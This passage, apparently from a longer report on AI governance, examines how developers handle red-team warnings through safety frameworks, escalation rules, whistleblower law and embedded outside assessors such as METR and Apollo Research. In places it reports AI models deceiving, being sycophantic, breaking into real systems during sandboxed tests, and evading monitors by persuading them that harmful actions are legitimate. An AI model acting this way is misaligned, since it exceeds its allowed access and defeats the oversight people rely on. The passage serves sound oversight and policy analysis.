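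The form of the evidence probably mattered too. Managers can easily outvote a tester who says a model feels off. It is harder for them to dismiss a score that is worse than the last model's on a test the company chose, especially if everyone agreed beforehand that the test would count. But a company can't compare scores without already having a test, and it is unlikely to set a release standard for something it doesn't measure. The GPT-6.1 decision had both test scores and a release standard behind it, and the GPT-4o decision had neither, so comparing them can't show which mattered more.

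OpenAI also changed in the 17 months between the two decisions. In 2025 it promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch, and in 2026 it withheld a model partly because of deception. It may have been keeping its promise, but it had also recently had to explain why its agents had broken into someone else's servers, and that might have led it to withhold the model even without the promise.

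Timing can't explain the difference at OpenAI, since both warnings came before launch. It may have mattered at Microsoft, because acting on a warning about a public product means taking something away from customers and often admitting that the launch was a mistake. Jones's evidence was stronger than the GPT-4o testers' in one respect, because anyone with access to the product could try the same prompts. Journalists could therefore check his claims, but nobody outside OpenAI could have checked the testers' feeling about an unreleased update.

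The dismissals don't fit in the table, because the dispute isn't about a particular release. They matter to red teams because a company with good tests and a strict release standard can still miss warnings if the people who hold the evidence aren't sure whom they may show it to.

### Warnings that outsiders never hear about

Like the famous stories about government red teams, these cases became public for unusual reasons, so they are a poor guide to how AI developers usually treat warnings. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o decision after withdrawing the update, and it confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra after a newspaper had reported it. If the GPT-4o update had been only slightly sycophantic, users might not have complained, and nobody outside the company would know that some testers had felt uneasy. The newspaper might have had nothing to report if OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra before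 planning a release date.

Outsiders therefore usually don't hear about two large groups of warnings: those that engineers act on, perhaps delaying the launch slightly, and those that managers dismiss and that either were mistaken or led to harm nobody traced back to the product. The first group includes a warning from Microsoft's red team about a flaw in an outdated video component, which the company then updated. Outsiders know about it only because the red team used it as an example in a paper.

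Visible cases can be a misleading guide to how often a company acts on warnings. In a hypothetical example, two companies each receive 200 serious warnings a year. The first acts on 150 and drops 50, and one in ten of the dropped warnings leads to a public failure. The second acts on 50 and drops 150, but because it has better luck or less dangerous products, only one in thirty of the dropped warnings leads to a public failure. Each company therefore has five public failures. If each also has one cancelled launch that is reported in the press, the two look identical from outside, although the first acts on three times as many warnings.

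Reporters look for failures and companies prefer to publicise the launches they cancelled on principle, so the bias makes companies seem worse than they are in some cases and better in others.

A developer could correct much of this by publishing each year how many releases it delayed or changed because of a warning, how many it launched despite a recorded objection, and how many of those objections later proved right or wrong.

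## Written rules on who decides, and outside checks on the decision

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a set of rules for testing models for extreme dangers and deciding how to respond. These frameworks cover catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, so the malicious link in the email assistant would probably never reach the people named in them. The company would deal with it through ordinary product management.

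Suppose instead a red team reports that a new model can break into a well-defended company network on its own. The builders reply that the testers gave the model hints no real attacker would have. If the testers are right, the model may have crossed a threshold above which the framework requires stronger safeguards, so somebody has to settle the argument.

### Where the dispute goes

Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the evidence goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel appointed by the company's leaders. The panel makes a recommendation, and its chair settles any disagreement. The chief executive or a designee then decides and may reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

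The panel must document its reasoning, but a tester whose finding it rejects has no stated right to attach an objection. The tester can still use OpenAI's general policy for raising concerns. Both the panel and the committee still existed in October 2026, when the three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed addressed a letter to them (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*).

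Anthropic's 2025 rules gave the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. Before deploying the model, they had to send their decision, the underlying report and any internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who choose some of the directors. The directors could therefore see internal criticism, but only after the two executives had decided.

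Anthropic has since reorganised the policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, includes rules for Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models, and for outside reviews of those reports. Anthropic (2026) also publishes a separate policy on reporting noncompliance and protecting the people who report it. But if the managers followed every step and then decided that the testers' hints were too generous, they broke no rule, so the red team may disagree but has no noncompliance to report.

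Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is the vaguest of the three. The February 2025 version left approval of the company's response to "appropriate" governance bodies and gave three councils as examples. A red teamer couldn't tell from the text which council would hear a dispute, or whether the testers could address that council. Google may have detailed procedures that it doesn't publish.

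Companies also revise these rules often. New versions of Anthropic's policy took effect on April 29, May 26 and July 8, 2026, so a dispute that started in spring could have ended under different rules. A red team that relies on a rule should record which version it means.

A red team benefits when its finding reaches the chief executive, who can delay any launch. But the chief executive also answers for the revenue the launch would bring in, and only the board has the authority to check that conflict of interest. Outsiders don't know how often either board has used its power over a disputed finding.

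### Anthropic's internal critics

Anthropic also has a team that criticises its own alignment work, meaning its efforts to make models behave as their developers intend. Evan Hubinger announced the team, called Alignment Stress-Testing, in January 2024. It looks for flaws in arguments as well as in models. If colleagues claim that their tests would expose a deceptive model, the team looks for ways such a model could pass them.

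The company published one of the team's reviews in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had assessed the risk that Anthropic's models, chiefly Claude Opus 4, would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, and judged it very low but not completely negligible. Hubinger and Daniel Ziegler reviewed the report for the Stress-Testing team, and METR, the nonprofit evaluator, reviewed it from outside. Both sets of reviewers saw evidence that the public didn't. They agreed with the risk assessment but doubted some of the arguments and evidence behind it.

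Bowman and colleagues didn't accept every criticism. They thought more time and discussion could have resolved some of the disagreements, but they published the report and both reviews without waiting for consensus. This was probably the right choice, because separate documents let the critics keep their own wording. When everyone has to sign the same text, the easiest way to reach agreement is to weaken the sharpest objections.

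A written dissent also lets people check later whether the reviewers were right. If a model misbehaves in a way they warned about, the company can't claim that nobody had thought of it. Readers can also give the reviewers' next warning a little less weight if their fears come to nothing. Few red teams have a public record that anyone could check this way.

According to Bowman and colleagues, the drafting and the two reviews led Anthropic to revise its account of how sabotage might happen and to change its alignment practices. Some of the changes were meant to make a model's written reasoning reflect more faithfully what the model is doing. Bank supervisors would count this as a sign of effective challenge because criticism led to changes, although it's unclear how much of this was due to the reviewers.

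The pilot was an easy case, though, because the models were already in use, no launch depended on the review, and the reviewers agreed with the main conclusion. It doesn't show whether Anthropic would publish an internal review that called a model too dangerous to release. Reviewers who expect publication may also soften their criticism, particularly when their names are on it and the company employs them.

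People outside a company can still read an internal review that the company doesn't publish. The evidence for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerned Anthropic's February 2026 report, included a draft of an internal review, five passages missing from the public version, and answers to more than two dozen questions. An internal critic who knows that METR will read the criticism has some protection against managers who would rather ignore it.

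Having inside and outside reviewers examine the same evidence is also a way to check for bias. If the insiders were consistently milder in their criticism over several reports, that would suggest that working at the company had affected their judgement. But they might also understand the systems better, so someone would need to check which group turned out to be right.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a review of the misalignment risk assessment by Claude, the company's own model. This is an easy way to catch weak arguments, but it should not count as an independent opinion, since the risk in question comes from Claude models.

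### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing employees for raising concerns, but it protects only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. This probably includes employees who test models for dangerous hacking ability, but not contractors or engineers who find a problem while trying out the product in their own time, as Shane Jones did at Microsoft.

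The employee also needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company is breaking SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Most red-team findings are far less serious. Other employment laws may cover a report of ordinary lawbreaking, but an engineer who merely rates a flaw too low hasn't broken the law.

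SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that skips a step in its own framework may be breaking the law, and a red teamer could report that to the state's attorney general. But a vague framework is harder to break than a precise one, so a developer takes on more legal risk if its framework names the person who must hear a disputed finding and sets a deadline.

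Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an internal channel through which the protected employees can report anonymously. The company must send monthly updates to the person who reported and inform its officers and directors every quarter. These requirements are a good remedy for unanswered findings, though they don't guarantee a decision. A company could reply "still under review" every month, but a year of such replies would be useful evidence of neglect.

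The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Under its chapter on safety and security, companies should let staff challenge decisions about severe risks and give the people who manage those risks enough independence to be unbiased. Companies should also remind workers of their whistleblowing policy every year, and not retaliate against workers who take information about such risks to the authorities.

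Signing is voluntary, however, and a promise to let staff challenge decisions is hard to enforce. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblowing directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors and former employees, but it works through member states' laws, so it may not protect a red teamer in San Francisco.

Retaliation is difficult to prove anywhere, because an employer can usually point to some other reason for a dismissal. SB 53 makes proving it a little easier. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Even so, the employee may spend years in court without a salary. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, sees the dismissals at OpenAI as evidence that letting the industry supervise itself is dangerous (*The White House wants AI companies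 to police themselves*, 2026).

SB 53 protects disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's superiors and certain colleagues who can investigate the problem. That list doesn't include outside assessors such as METR and Apollo Research, so a red teamer who shows them a disputed finding depends mainly on the company's permission.

### Outsiders with a desk inside the company

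Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly worked from what a company chose to send them. In a pilot early that year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR used this access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examines the risk from AI agents that the companies use themselves.

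The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that, under an October 2026 arrangement, Anthropic gave six METR staff company equipment, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information from them, such as customer data, legally privileged advice and the architecture of its models. It encourages employees to talk to the six as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. METR's other staff can't see the six-person team's work.

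METR can publish its analysis without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can demand that METR remove information in certain categories, and it has the final say on what belongs in them. METR may then state publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but the agreements OpenAI announced in November are narrower. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody was forcing it to, but he thinks the programme breaks Altman's promise.

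| Assessor | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal tools and systems | No approval needed; Anthropic can remove set categories of information |
| METR at OpenAI | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one very large training run | Publishes independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
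| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected alignment tests, for six weeks | Its own report, with nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly informs OpenAI's researchers, and also publishes some of what it learns |

Transluce is unusually frank about its terms and states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious limit because the risk from models the public never sees was one of the main reasons for putting assessors inside.

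If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can go directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which receives its complete, unredacted findings. The directors will therefore read the assessor's own words, including results the public can't see. An internal red team's finding may pass through several managers before it reaches the directors.

The rules on talking to employees matter most to a red team. NPR reports that Apollo Research's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that employees are useful because they reveal what an outsider has missed.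 Apollo Research had argued in September that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, controls and norms as on the model. Assessors can read the official procedures, but they need to talk to staff to find out whether anyone follows them.

Apollo Research also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the assessors establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, the assessors may disclose the refusal.

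Suppose a red teamer tells Apollo Research that managers cut a retest from 2,000 attempts to 200 so that a finding could be closed before launch. The assessors can't print this without confirmation. They could ask for the test log, which would prove how many attempts the team made, or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. The rule has some merit, since an employee may be mistaken or bear a grudge, but it makes written records much more valuable than conversation. A red team that wants outsiders to check its disputes should record how many attempts it planned, how many it made, and who changed the plan.

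### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR published its best-known criticism of Anthropic on October 20, 2026, five days after Anthropic announced the new access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was still written under older terms, which let Anthropic veto publication or redact anything, and was based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during its checks.

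They agreed with Anthropic that, as of July 15, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers didn't intend). But they disagreed about the reason. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

Readers need to know the reason for the conclusion, as well as that METR and Anthropic agreed on it, because the reason determines how long the conclusion will hold. A company can safely put off fixing the email assistant's malicious link problem while the assistant reads only internal mail, but not once it reads external mail. Similarly, a risk that is low because models are weak will rise as they improve, unless the safeguards improve too.

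Jurkovic and colleagues also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. One of the report's tests was meant to show how well a model could evade the company's monitoring, but it left out some obvious tactics, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action is legitimate. Models had since used such tactics in real incidents. The reviewers also thought that one incident was of a kind the report had argued was unlikely, which cast doubt on the argument as a whole.

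The confidential version contained examples of troubling behaviour and of how the monitoring had responded. After reading these, the reviewers rated two ways of sabotaging safety research as riskier, and the monitoring as weaker, than they would have from public information alone. They recommended publishing four of the withheld items, red teaming the monitoring system from end to end, and considering how an AI might corrupt Anthropic's own decisions about safety.

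This is good evidence that outsiders can disagree publicly with a company that gives them access. It's weaker evidence about whether the company listens, because that depends on what Anthropic does about the recommendations.

Two further METR publications, both dated November 5, came from an assessment with much more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. When two informed groups look at the same evidence and disagree about whether a model has crossed such a threshold, it can't serve its purpose of settling arguments in advance.

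The assessment also exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private reports. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public August report stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just under two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was accurate as an estimate but sounded more certain than the private one. Only someone who had read both versions could have noticed the difference, as when a tester changes "14 in 100" to "some cases".

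However, readers have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a real concern. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, a broader right than its October announcement described, which covered only set categories. The terms at the top of each assessment are therefore worth reading as well as the programme's announcement.

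### Do outsiders restore independence?

The best argument for embedded assessors is that they can know the company well without depending on it, which an internal red team can't easily do. METR's six staff can see nearly as much as an employee, but Anthropic doesn't decide their promotions. If they think a finding deserves more attention, they can say so in public, whereas doing that might end an employee's career.

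An outside check can improve a company's work before the outsiders start reading, because preparing the records can reveal what is missing from them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While assembling transcripts for METR, it realised that the search had missed a set of them, which contained a fourth incident. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Anthropic might have noticed the gap anyway.

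Sceptics reply that the company can end the arrangement at any time. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has close ties to Anthropic, too few staff, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

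The point about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside the largest banks, but a bank can't tell its examiner to leave. Expelling METR would embarrass Anthropic, which gives METR some leverage. A company can narrow an assessor's access much more quietly, by declining requests or defining the task tightly. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported on December 4 that Apollo Research's head of research had complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". The account is short, and OpenAI may see the matter differently, but the complaint shows why Apollo Research had considered the right to describe its working conditions essential to the deal.

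Money can weaken independence too. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond the cost of computing, equipment and workspace. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work, according to 春夏冬, although Anthropic would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or a government. Neither source of funding exists yet. In OpenAI's programme, Goodfire's findings go mainly to the company's own researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compares to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods.

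Assessors might also make employees more guarded. An engineer who used to casually mention shortcuts to the red team may keep quiet if they could end up in a public report, and the red team would then lose some of the information that gives it an advantage over outsiders. Assessors could instead make employees more open, because some people will tell a stranger what they wouldn't tell a colleague who knows their boss. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

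The rules on contact probably strongly influence whether staff talk to outside safety organisations. Anthropic explicitly encourages its staff to talk to METR. Staff at OpenAI know that the company keeps a list of approved contacts and that it recently dismissed the colleague who had dealt with METR on a sensitive investigation. Whatever the reason for that dismissal, a cautious employee would want written permission first. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

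A developer could also give outside assessors automatic access to every serious finding that managers have rejected or deferred, along with the reasons. Assessors would then see the disputes without relying on an employee who may be afraid to report them, and managers would know that the assessors might read their reasons.

### Whether the rules work

A published rule shows what a company has promised, but not whether testers know the rule exists, whether the Safety Advisory Group reads what they send it, or whether a board committee has ever changed a decision. METR's criticism of Anthropic's monitoring is a reason for caution, because Anthropic had described the system in detail but the examples of it at work were less reassuring than the description.

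A company can test its escalation route just as it tests its models. With the board committee's agreement, one red teamer could submit a realistic but invented finding that would require stopping a launch if it were true. The committee would record who received the finding, how long each person kept it, and whether anyone changed its severity rating or removed the uncomfortable parts. The company should tell staff in advance that it runs such drills, but not when, because keeping the practice secret would damage the trust that red teams rely on. The drill should end before anyone cancels a real launch or loses a week of work.

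A drill can't reproduce the pressure of a real launch with a great deal of money at stake, so passing one would prove little. The developer would learn much more from a failure. If an invented finding sits unread for three weeks because the person named in the framework has changed jobs, a real one would probably have gone unread too.
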